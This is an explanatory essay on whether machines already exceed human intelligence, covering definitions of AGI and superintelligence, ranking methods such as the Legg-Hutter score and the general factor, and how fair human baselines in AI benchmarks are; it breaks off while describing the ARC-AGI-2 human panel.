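# Whether machine intelligence already exceeds human intelligence, measure by measure

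## What does it mean to say that a machine is more intelligent than a person?

People have compared machine and human intelligence for as long as there have been computers. For most of that time they compared single skills, such as arithmetic or chess, at which a purpose-built machine could eventually beat anyone. People now ask whether machines are more intelligent than humans in general, because a single large language model (LLM) can translate a contract, write software and work on a mathematical proof. An LLM is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical operations. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

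Serious thinkers disagree about whether machine intelligence already exceeds human intelligence. The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be expert in every complex subject at once, which no human can. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says in CBS News' September 2026 report *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". The two may disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them, since Smith grants that humans are still better at some things. Much of the dispute arises because the claim "machines are already more intelligent than people" doesn't specify which machine, which people, which tasks, or whether to count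 only results or also the resources spent on them.

In these comparisons, intelligence means what a system can do, learn or work out. Being better than a person at these things does not by itself show whether a machine is conscious, meaning whether it experiences anything. Nor does it show how much the machine matters morally, just as being better at chess does not make one person matter more than another.

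### How a language model works

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Common words usually take one token and rare words take several. The model's learning is stored in its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Large models have many billions of parameters, which people often compare loosely to the connections between brain cells.

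Training starts from random parameters, and a random network predicts badly. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a trained model gives "Paris" a high probability, while an untrained one rates it about as likely as "teaspoon". The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to mark the result. The usual measure of error is the logarithmic loss:

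loss = −log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the bit, the information gained by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The result is one bit when *p* is 1/2, three bits when *p* is 1/8, and zero when *p* is 1.

Backpropagation then works backward from the output, layer by layer, calculating for each parameter whether a small increase would have raised or lowered the loss, and by how much. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process on more text, through trillions of tokens in the largest training runs. The model learns grammar and geography to the extent that they help it predict, without anyone programming them in.

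*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, points out that standard practice now involves more than prediction. Developers add a stage of training that includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. They also have the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and they connect it to tools such as a search engine.

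A finished model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. The user's words go into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. People often compare this window with human working memory. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Anything the model works out along the way is lost once it leaves the window, unless the surrounding software stores it. Genewein and colleagues list learning that continues beyond the window among the large open problems.

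### The four choices

"The machine" can mean the trained model alone, answering from its parameters, or the model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and tasks. A model with a calculator and a search engine can do things that the model alone cannot, and tools extend what a person can do in much the same way.

A less obvious candidate is the learning procedure, meaning the network design and training method that turned raw text into a working model. Genewein and colleagues draw this distinction when discussing AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer can fully run. They argue that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with an LLM's design and training algorithm, while a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same data. An adult is likewise the result of decades of learning, on top of whatever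 evolution built into the brain, so a trained model compares most naturally with an adult, and a training procedure with a child's ability to learn. A machine could know more than any adult and still need far more examples than a child to learn something new.

The machine in the comparison could also be many copies of one model. A trained model is a file of numbers, so its owner can run thousands of copies at once. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that a "massive cluster of AIs" would certainly count as superintelligence if together they were smarter than all 8 billion humans.

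"People" is no clearer a term than "machine", and if several machines may be counted together, several people arguably may be too. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, a critical study of how the AI companies reached their present products, observe that the usual definitions would fit a comparison with the best human at each task, a randomly chosen human, or an average of humanity. They add that some discussions compare the machine with many people at once. The choice can change the answer. A system that drafts a better legal letter than the median adult may still draft a worse one than a specialist solicitor, and a law firm is harder to beat than a single solicitor.

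Human performance also depends on the tools people have. Someone with a library and a computer can do more than the same person without them. Genewein and colleagues take this to an absurd extreme, where humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task.

The large AI companies differ in their published accounts of which tasks count. Fletcher and Vu Khan quote OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", Google's "most cognitive tasks" and Microsoft's description of a common view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches humans "at all tasks". A single missing ability would disprove a claim about all tasks, while testing a claim about most tasks requires a way of counting them, and there is no agreed method. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes weighting jobs by money. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if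 an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and "transformative AI" has arrived once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This method produces a number but gives unpaid work no weight. The Legg-Hutter score is more abstract and averages performance over every task that a computer could in principle represent.

Smith thinks it is a mistake to require that a machine be better than humans at everything before calling it more intelligent. He writes in Noahpinion that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and that his rabbit distinguishes sounds more finely than he can, yet nobody concludes that humans are not truly intelligent. Humans came to dominate the planet without being the best at everything. The analogy counts against requiring superiority at every task, but Smith has to argue separately that the tasks on which machines now excel are the ones that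 matter most.

The last choice is whether to judge intelligence only by results. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. According to Fletcher and Vu Khan, his reason is that a developer can raise a system's score on known tasks with enough data or narrow tuning, and the score is then a poor guide to how the system will cope with something unfamiliar. Pei Wang, another AI researcher, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By either standard, a machine that outscores a person after reading vastly more text may still be less intelligent.

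For many purposes, it doesn't matter how efficiently a machine learned. A translator can lose work to a model even if the model had to read more than she did to learn the job. Results better predict how a system will do on tasks like those it was prepared for, but efficiency matters more for unfamiliar tasks. A machine can also be efficient with one resource, such as data, time, energy or money, and wasteful with another.

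### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

AGI usually means a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence usually means one far more capable than humans at virtually all of them. Precise definitions vary widely.

The oldest definition in regular use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine that outdoes even the cleverest individual. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a similar standard in *Superintelligence* (2009), which described a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains. His 2014 book of the same title distinguished three forms, which have reference entries on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement: *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*.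 The table lists these alongside more recent definitions, roughly in order of how demanding they are.

| Term | Source | Human standard | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Genewein and colleagues | The median human | Most cognitive tasks |
| AGI | OpenAI, in Fletcher and Vu Khan | "Humans", not specified further; the system must outperform them | Most economically valuable work |
| Speed superintelligence | EA Forum, after Bostrom | A typical human mind, but much faster | Whatever such a mind can do |
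| Quality superintelligence | EA Forum, after Bostrom | At least as fast as a typical mind and qualitatively much more intelligent | Not specified |
| Ultraintelligent machine | Good | Any individual, however clever, by a wide margin | All intellectual activities |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom | The best human brains, by a wide margin | Every significant cognitive domain |
| Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute petition, in CBS News | All humans, by a significant margin | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
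| Collective superintelligence | EA Forum, after Bostrom | Any current cognitive system, by a wide margin | Many very general domains |
| Superintelligence | Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010 | Virtually all tasks |

The top and bottom rows set vastly different standards. Genewein and colleagues ask for a system that reliably beats groups of at least 10,000 experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a group would put in at least 100,000 years of expert labour. The researchers limit the imaginary experts to 2010 technology so that they cannot build a superintelligence to do the job. A machine could meet Good's standard, outdoing every living scientist individually, and still fall short of a research field. Genewein and colleagues also recognise a wide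 middle ground, and think a system at expert level in every field, but not above it, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too.

Good measured his machine against the cleverest individual to mark the point at which he expected improvement to continue without human designers. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed everyone at all such activities could design better machines than people can. A standard set at the median human would not have marked that point.

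Under Bostrom's speed form, a program with the mind of an average adult would count as superintelligent if it ran a thousand times faster, even if it never had a thought that the adult could not have had with enough time. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel, an example of the collective form, would find it only a little sooner. The quality form concerns tasks that humans cannot in practice do at all. Large companies show that an advantage in one form does not guarantee an advantage in the others. A company can design every part of a smartphone, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes, but no number of employees will write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists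 would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded.

The petition's phrase "all humans" can mean either each person individually, which is Good's standard, or everyone together, which is the case Tegmark described.

The first AGI is unlikely to resemble a median person. Genewein and colleagues expect it to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman in many respects. It must at least match the median person across most tasks, but its capabilities above that minimum may be very uneven, or "jagged". The definition of AGI can also have financial consequences. According to Fletcher and Vu Khan, leaked documents showed that Microsoft and OpenAI had tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits, a measure of business performance that reflects intelligence only indirectly.

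### Abilities that stopped counting as intelligence

The abilities that people regard as intelligent have also changed over time. In the Middle Ages people kept the word "genius" for those with the best memories, according to Five Books' recommendation of *The Book of Memory*, Mary Carruthers's study of medieval memory. Calculation "was demoted from intellectual to mechanical activity" between roughly 1800 and 1970, the historian of science Lorraine Daston writes in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*.

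Daston's account begins before there were reliable calculating machines. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to compute some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, and divided the labour as in a pin factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight trained "algebraicists" broke these into simple steps, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the millions of additions and subtractions. Charles Babbage, who designed an early mechanical computer, wrote in 1832 that this work "may almost be termed mechanical", though people had done all of it. Calculating prodigies lost standing too. Childhood feats of arithmetic had once seemed early signs of genius in Gauss and Euler, but by the 1890s, Daston writes, such talents were vaudeville entertainment. In that decade the psychologist Alfred Binet tested two prodigies and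 decided that their real gifts were memory and attention. One of them lost to a department-store cashier at multiplying small numbers, though he won on longer problems.

The computer scientist Larry Tesler summarized the pattern around 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He gives this wording in *CV*, where he complains that people usually misquote it as a remark about artificial intelligence. He explained the pattern by saying that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

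On this reading, people have kept changing the standard for intelligence as machines met it. If an ability stops counting whenever a machine acquires it, no machine can ever qualify, and the claim that machines are not intelligent no longer depends on evidence. The other reading is that people were learning what intelligence is. They had only seen calculation or good chess in beings who could also do many other things, so they took those skills as signs of the rest. Machines that had one such skill and no others showed that the signs were unreliable. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, made a related complaint about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says its victory revealed nothing about how people play chess. That is a fair objection to Deep Blue as psychology, but not to its ability to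 win at chess.

Daston's history supports the second reading for calculation, at least in part. Prony's workers had shown that people could produce advanced tables with very little mathematics, and no machine was involved that might have threatened anyone's pride. But not all of the evidence is independent of machines, because the later arguments that calculating prodigies were rarely great mathematicians featured prominently in treatises on calculating machines. A reasonable test is whether the reason for removing an ability from the list would apply equally to a person. The objection that "it is only a machine" fails this test, but narrowness passes, since few people would call someone brilliant who could only multiply.

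Stipulating a definition cannot settle the question, because the word "intelligent" means what people use it to mean, as *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) argues, and usage is still shifting. Smith accepts that calculation and memorisation stopped counting as intelligence because they were narrow abilities. He argues in Noahpinion that they should count again because machines are no longer narrow: the same system now combines a computer's speed and memory with roughly human-level language and reasoning. He adds that most AGI benchmarks test what computers could not do in 2021, so they leave out the abilities in which machines had overtaken people long before.

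## Can humans and machines be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Saying that machines have become more intelligent than people means ranking them, and ranking minds with several abilities requires some way of combining those abilities. An example with invented scores shows how much the ranking depends on the method used to combine them. A person and a machine take three tests, each scored out of 100.

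| | Factual knowledge | Mathematics | Remembering new information for weeks | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 20%, 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 64 |
| Machine | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 54 |

The machine leads by ten points if the three tests count equally, but the person leads if memory counts for more than about 47% of the total and the other two tests share the rest equally. The scores give no reason to prefer either set of weights. The ranking also depends on how hard the tests are. If the mathematics test were much harder, and the machine got 20 and the person 10, the two would tie on equal weights, although neither had changed.

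A stricter method avoids averages and ranks one mind above another only if the first is at least as good at everything and better at something. Neither humans nor machines meet this standard, so the method does not rank either above the other.

### Averaging over every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to derive the weights from mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their score is:

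Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

Here *π* is the agent, treated as a rule that picks an action given everything the agent has seen and done so far. Each *μ* is an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. *E* is the set of all environments a computer could in principle run, with total reward capped at one so that the sum stays finite. V(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in *μ*.

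K(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent therefore gains most from doing well in simple environments, but every environment counts toward its score. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, argue that this preference for simplicity follows from first principles in information theory. AIXI, the ideal learning agent, has the highest possible score by definition.

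The score puts every agent on one continuous scale, and the formula gives no human ability special weight. But no one can calculate it, because finding K(*μ*) requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will eventually do. Genewein and colleagues note that algorithms can approximate AIXI from below, though the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing for each small improvement. Nobody has placed a human on the scale, and Genewein and colleagues use the score only as a guide to what "more intelligent" could mean.

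The formula also still depends partly on a choice of weights. The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the basic computer assumed to run it. On a machine with a built-in command for chess, the rules of chess take only a few bits. Any reference machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter of fixed length, so program lengths differ by at most a constant. That constant is harmless for many theorems, but in the Legg-Hutter score it is part of an exponent, so a 100-bit interpreter can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the score is entirely subjective for this reason, and that a bad choice of reference machine can make even AIXI behave badly.

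Another complaint is that hardly any of these environments resemble our world. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the set to tasks of present and future human interest, which would make the score more relevant. But someone would then have to decide which tasks qualify and how much each should count, a decision the formula was meant to replace.

### The general factor in people and in models

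Psychologists weight tests according to how people's scores correlate. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. Researchers usually look for *g* with the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. This sum usually captures 40 to 60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The *g* factors from two independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and *g* strongly predicts educational attainment and job performance.

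Psychologists still dispute what *g* is. It may be a real capacity, such as the speed at which the brain processes information, or it may be a by-product of the tests. If each test draws on many small abilities, and different tests share some of them, the scores will correlate even without a single underlying capacity.

Language models show the same pattern more strongly. Krakauer treated models as the test-takers and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) as the tests. Among 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. That share is lower in larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that an earlier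 analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 65.6%.

Part of Krakauer's 90% is progress over time. If children aged five to fifteen took the same tests, all abilities would seem closely linked, because the older children would do better on every test. Later models likewise beat earlier ones at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the time trend, the factor still captured 77%. Overlapping training text and developers' tuning of their models for known benchmarks could also produce some of the correlation.

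Some evidence suggests that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The second figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer does not treat it as statistically established. After subtracting the factor, he also found that models unusually good at competition mathematics tended to be good at advanced science, while those unusually good at school arithmetic tended to be good at coding. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also fits a single factor to benchmark results, but cites other work that finds three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

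Even a strong factor in both groups would not put people and machines on one scale. Each factor summarises differences within its own group, and the weights that best separate models may differ from those that best separate people. A factor also leaves out abilities that everyone in the group shares. Nearly every healthy adult can remember a conversation from the day before, so this ability explains little of the variation between adults, however much they rely on it. A person who does well at mathematics can almost certainly do this too, but a language model that does well at mathematics may not be able to.

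### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) aims to cover the abilities that people take for granted. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in every mental ability that adult has. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of broad and narrow abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The list has ten domains, each worth ten points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

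| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, following the plot of a film | 2 | 4 |
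| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reaction time, reading speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. It also scored zero for retrieval accuracy because it made things up too often. These results are for models available in 2025 and are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The definition's tasks are assessed by hand, so someone must go through them again to produce a new score.

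The total score cannot show that a machine is ahead of people, because no domain can contribute more than ten points. A model that knew a hundred times as much as an educated adult would get the same mark for knowledge as one that only equalled the adult. The score is still useful for deciding whether a system has reached AGI, because it measures how far the system falls short of a human standard.

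Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that the ten abilities are not equally important to general intelligence. He imagines one system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage, and another that scores 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. Both systems gain nine points from these scores, but he doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent, whereas a slow one might be.

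Equal weighting is one problem with an ordinary average. Another is that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. The ordinary average puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, but *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same ten scores by a method in which weak domains lower the total more, and gives GPT-5 about 24%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give zero because GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage.

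*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) defends the list on the grounds that the theory fixes the ten domains in advance, so nobody can quietly drop one that a favoured model fails. But it distinguishes the theory, which originated independently, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests for machines and weight them. Research on people supports the list of abilities much better than it supports a total score.

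### Dominance, and teams of people

Ranking by dominance doesn't require weighting the tests, and the difficulty of each test doesn't matter as long as the order of the scores stays the same. But it leaves most pairs unranked. If Smith is right that chimpanzees have better working memory than people, then humans do not dominate chimpanzees, though few would hesitate to call humans more intelligent.

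Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments in the Legg-Hutter score. Whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and another rewards the second's. A machine can therefore dominate people only on a limited set of tasks, such as those that people care about.

Even on a limited list, beating individuals is easier than beating people who work together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, explore this with an economic model in which people and AI agents form firms. In their main example, a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. They measure competence by the harmonic mean, which punishes a weak skill heavily:

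2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

The coder and the writer each have a competence of 1.8 alone. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at coding and 5 at writing, and has a competence of 5. A machine with a skill of 4 at both tasks would be more competent than any of these people but less competent than the team.

In the model, the set of all such averages is called the capability envelope. A machine could lie outside this envelope, and so outperform every possible team on this measure, without being the best at any skill. For example, a machine with a skill of 6 at both tasks is beyond every mixture of coders and writers, although the coder still writes better code and the writer better prose.

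Imas and colleagues set a higher bar for a "supercompetent" machine, which must exceed every human at every productive skill. Such a machine also beats every mixture at those skills, because an average is never higher than its highest member. A "superintelligent" machine must dominate the whole envelope, which also includes coordination, meaning how well an agent works with others. In their example, two coordinators are poor at both coding and writing and would come last on any test of individuals, yet adding them to twelve specialists raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0. When the researchers introduce a supercompetent machine whose coordination is still limited, the human coordinators keep their jobs and work alongside copies of it.

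People benefit from working in teams because their strengths differ. Copies of a single model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so a team of them has the same average skills as one copy.

These numbers are invented, and the researchers stress that they are not forecasting. The result also depends on averaging the skills of a team's members. An average suits some measures of output per head, but a team can also give all the code to the coder and all the prose to the writer. If quality is what matters, the team would then work at level 9 in both and beat the machine, which has a skill of 6. For a mathematical proof, the best member's ability may matter far more than the average.

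### Whether human intelligence is general

Some researchers think the search for a common scale is a mistake. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter hold that humans and machines cannot be ranked on a common ladder. Krakauer suggests speaking of the "dimension of intelligence" instead, so that animals, people and AI systems can occupy different regions of a space of abilities. Such a space fits the evidence from test scores better than a single scale does. It still lets us compare one ability at a time, and it does not rule out a machine that one day outperforms people on every ability they care about.

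In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue against using humans as the standard of generality, because evolution specialised people in what they needed to survive in the physical world. They argue that people think of themselves as general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Walking feels easier than chess to people, but chess proved much easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary programs beat him easily.

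Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in all computable environments, as in the Legg-Hutter score. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Hassabis takes general intelligence to mean being able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He says human brains are "extremely general" in this sense. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind, because a person's time, memory and attention are finite, and within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

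Both sides have a point, but neither argument helps much in deciding whether people or machines are ahead. A cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run a program that learns any computable task, so brains are not unique in meeting Hassabis's standard. The reply's standard would make every possible system a specialist, not just people, because any system with limited resources can handle only a tiny fraction of all problems. People differ from a chess program in the range of tasks they can learn in a lifetime, which is a difference of degree.

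Goldfeder and colleagues would therefore judge an AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. Their goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do, and can also do useful things humans cannot. Their approach is close to Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and it has the advantage that learning speed can be measured. But one system may learn languages faster while another learns to handle tools faster. To rank them overall, someone still has to decide which tasks are important and how much each counts.

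## What makes a test of humans against machines fair?

A comparison can mislead even when everyone agrees on which task matters. Suppose a machine scores higher than people on a reading test. The machine may read better, but it may also have seen the questions during training, or the people may have been badly paid and rushed. If the machine scores lower, the reason may also have little to do with how well it reads.

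### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone comparing people with machines should borrow this distinction from researchers who study infants and animals. Babies stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. They also drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry that they will fall, which might suggest that they know nothing about gravity, but they may do this only because they can't control their hands well.

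Allowing for such obstacles can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. When researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language instead, it learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that it lacked the ability to learn grammar.

Machines have failed because of the test format too. Researchers made images that look like meaningless patterns to people, but image-recognition networks confidently labelled them as familiar objects. One network called a pattern of grey bars a crossword puzzle. The network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person could say "grey bars", so its answer didn't necessarily mean that it saw nothing like what people see. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from a few of the network's labels for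 each pattern, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. At least some of the odd answers came from the limited choice of labels.

The same thing has happened with language models. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", "are" has to agree with "keys", several words earlier. One team found that people handled such sentences better than models. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given only the task. When he added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024, *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*).

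A machine can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Its developers later found that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often included a ruler when photographing malignant lesions but not benign ones. The network's accuracy on those photographs would be a poor guide to how well it diagnoses patients in a clinic that uses rulers differently.

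Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, such as a simulated retina that blurs its input. They can give people a machine's limitation, as in the experiment with labels. Or they can give each side a version of the task that suits it. For example, people can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses once the piece shrinks past a certain size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually when researchers picked the pieces by testing people, but it collapsed in the same way when another team picked them by testing networks.

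Machines still fail some tests that meet these conditions. Nine image networks could learn to judge whether one shape was inside another, but were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and the experimenters ruled out eyesight as an explanation, so Firestone accepts this as a real difference. The finding applies to the networks of that time, and newer designs need their own tests.

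Firestone was mainly interested in whether machines process images as people do, but the method also applies to the question of which performs better. This includes tests that favour machines. When researchers compare people with language models at predicting the next token, the models have already practised the task trillions of times.

### How researchers get a human score

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test as the machine, under stated conditions. Researchers sometimes measure it much less carefully than the machine's score, as with SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks from 2019. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on SuperGLUE's public ranking, which many people took as evidence that machines had superhuman language understanding.

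*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where the human scores came from. On almost every task, the machines answered the whole test and people answered only part of it. On one task, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the total. Average pay was $3.60 an hour on one task and $23.75 on six others, and the researchers suspect that low pay made people less accurate. For some tasks, they found little information about who the people were or what instructions they had.

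The organisers also scored people's answers differently across tasks, averaging individuals' scores on one task but taking a majority vote on most. If five people are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. So low pay may have made the human baseline too low on some tasks, while voting made it higher than a typical individual's score on others.

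*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) found that one claim of better-than-human image classification used a single person as its human baseline. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the methods in use were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

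Some recent benchmarks are more carefully designed, but they still test very different things. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on biological work that matters for biosecurity. *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement about which experiments to run, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests the ability to build AI agents for businesses.

| | ABC-Bench | TasteVal | AppSci-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Biologists with a PhD or similar experience | 24 researchers with directly relevant experience | Two people per task, none of them its author |
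| Time | Up to five hours per task | 4–16 hours of paid reading, then the same time limit as the AI | About four hours per task |
| AI help | None | An AI writes the code, but may not help design experiments or interpret results | An AI coding assistant |
| Human score | The average expert | The best attempt at each task | Each attempt separately |

ABC-Bench compares an AI with the average expert, while TasteVal compares it with the best attempt, which is a higher standard even if the experts are equally good. The best attempt also tends to improve as researchers recruit more people, so "better than the best human" means little without the number of people tested. On AppSci-Bench, the AI agent did worse than the stronger human attempt on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead. The people could use the same underlying model as the agent, so the test compares an AI working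 alone with a person working with an AI. A win for the person doesn't show that people would win unaided.

Time limits can reverse a result. RE-Bench tested AI agents from 2024 on research engineering in AI. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that the agents outscored human experts when both had two hours but fell behind when both had eight, because people gained more from the extra time. The amount of computing a model may use can also change the result. Millière and Rathkopf note that the same model can fail a problem and then solve it when allowed to write out more reasoning first. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar games, one model's score also differed greatly between two harnesses.

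Recruitment is another source of error. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated how long various problems take people, using participants from the research team's own professional networks. Contacts of AI researchers may well be quicker at logic puzzles than most people. The participants solved 495 of the 733 problems they attempted, and the paper used only the successful attempts to estimate times. This is reasonable for estimating how long a solution takes, but it leaves out the time people spent on problems they never solved.

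There is no single correct human baseline, so the best protection against an unfair comparison is to publish the details of the one used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for reports of how many people took part, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the machine's. Developers who report no human baseline should explain why. K-Bench has no human baseline and states that the gap between its scores and human performance is unknown.

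### The human panel in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 shows how much a comparison between humans and machines depends on the choice of human score, even when researchers test people carefully. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people from many occupations in 90-minute sessions. They paid each person $115–150 plus $5 for every task solved.

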